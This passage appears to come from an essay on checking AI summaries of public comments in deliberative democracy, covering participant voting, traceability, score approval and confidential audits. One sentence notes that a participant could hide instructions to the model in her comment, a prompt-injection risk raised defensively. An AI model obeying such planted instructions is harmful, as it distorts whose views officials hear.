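A second language model can check the first cheaply, but it may share the first one's blind spots. Participants know best what they meant. Fish and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes cases, participants should vote on one another's statements as well as on those the procedure produced. The developer would adopt the result only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no overlooked group. This would also limit the damage from a participant who hides instructions to the model in her comment. The check requires another round of voting and cannot detect a group whose shared opinion nobody put into words.

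*Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck's August 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, proposes standards for governments that use AI to digest public comments. Summaries should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it. There should also be a clear link between what officials hear and what they decide.

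A developer could make a summary traceable by linking each sentence to the comments behind it. That helps people whose comments the summary misrepresents, but someone whose comment was left out will find no sentence to contest. She would need a way to look up her comment and see which sentences, if any, are based on it.

Before counting the scores that a model inferred from a participant's comment, a developer could also ask her to approve or correct them, much as participants in the moral graph study could edit their values cards. Reading three scores takes seconds, compared with the minutes she spent writing. Some people will click "yes" without looking. To estimate how many, the developer could show a few randomly chosen participants deliberately wrong scores, count how many object, and then tell them the scores were wrong.

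Outsiders are better placed than any single participant to check whether the model misreads some groups more than others, but they need the original comments. Fish and colleagues published their participants' full responses, but what people write about abortion can include details that friends would recognise. Where that is a danger, a developer could give the comments to independent auditors who agree to keep them confidential, and publish only the error rates they find for each group.
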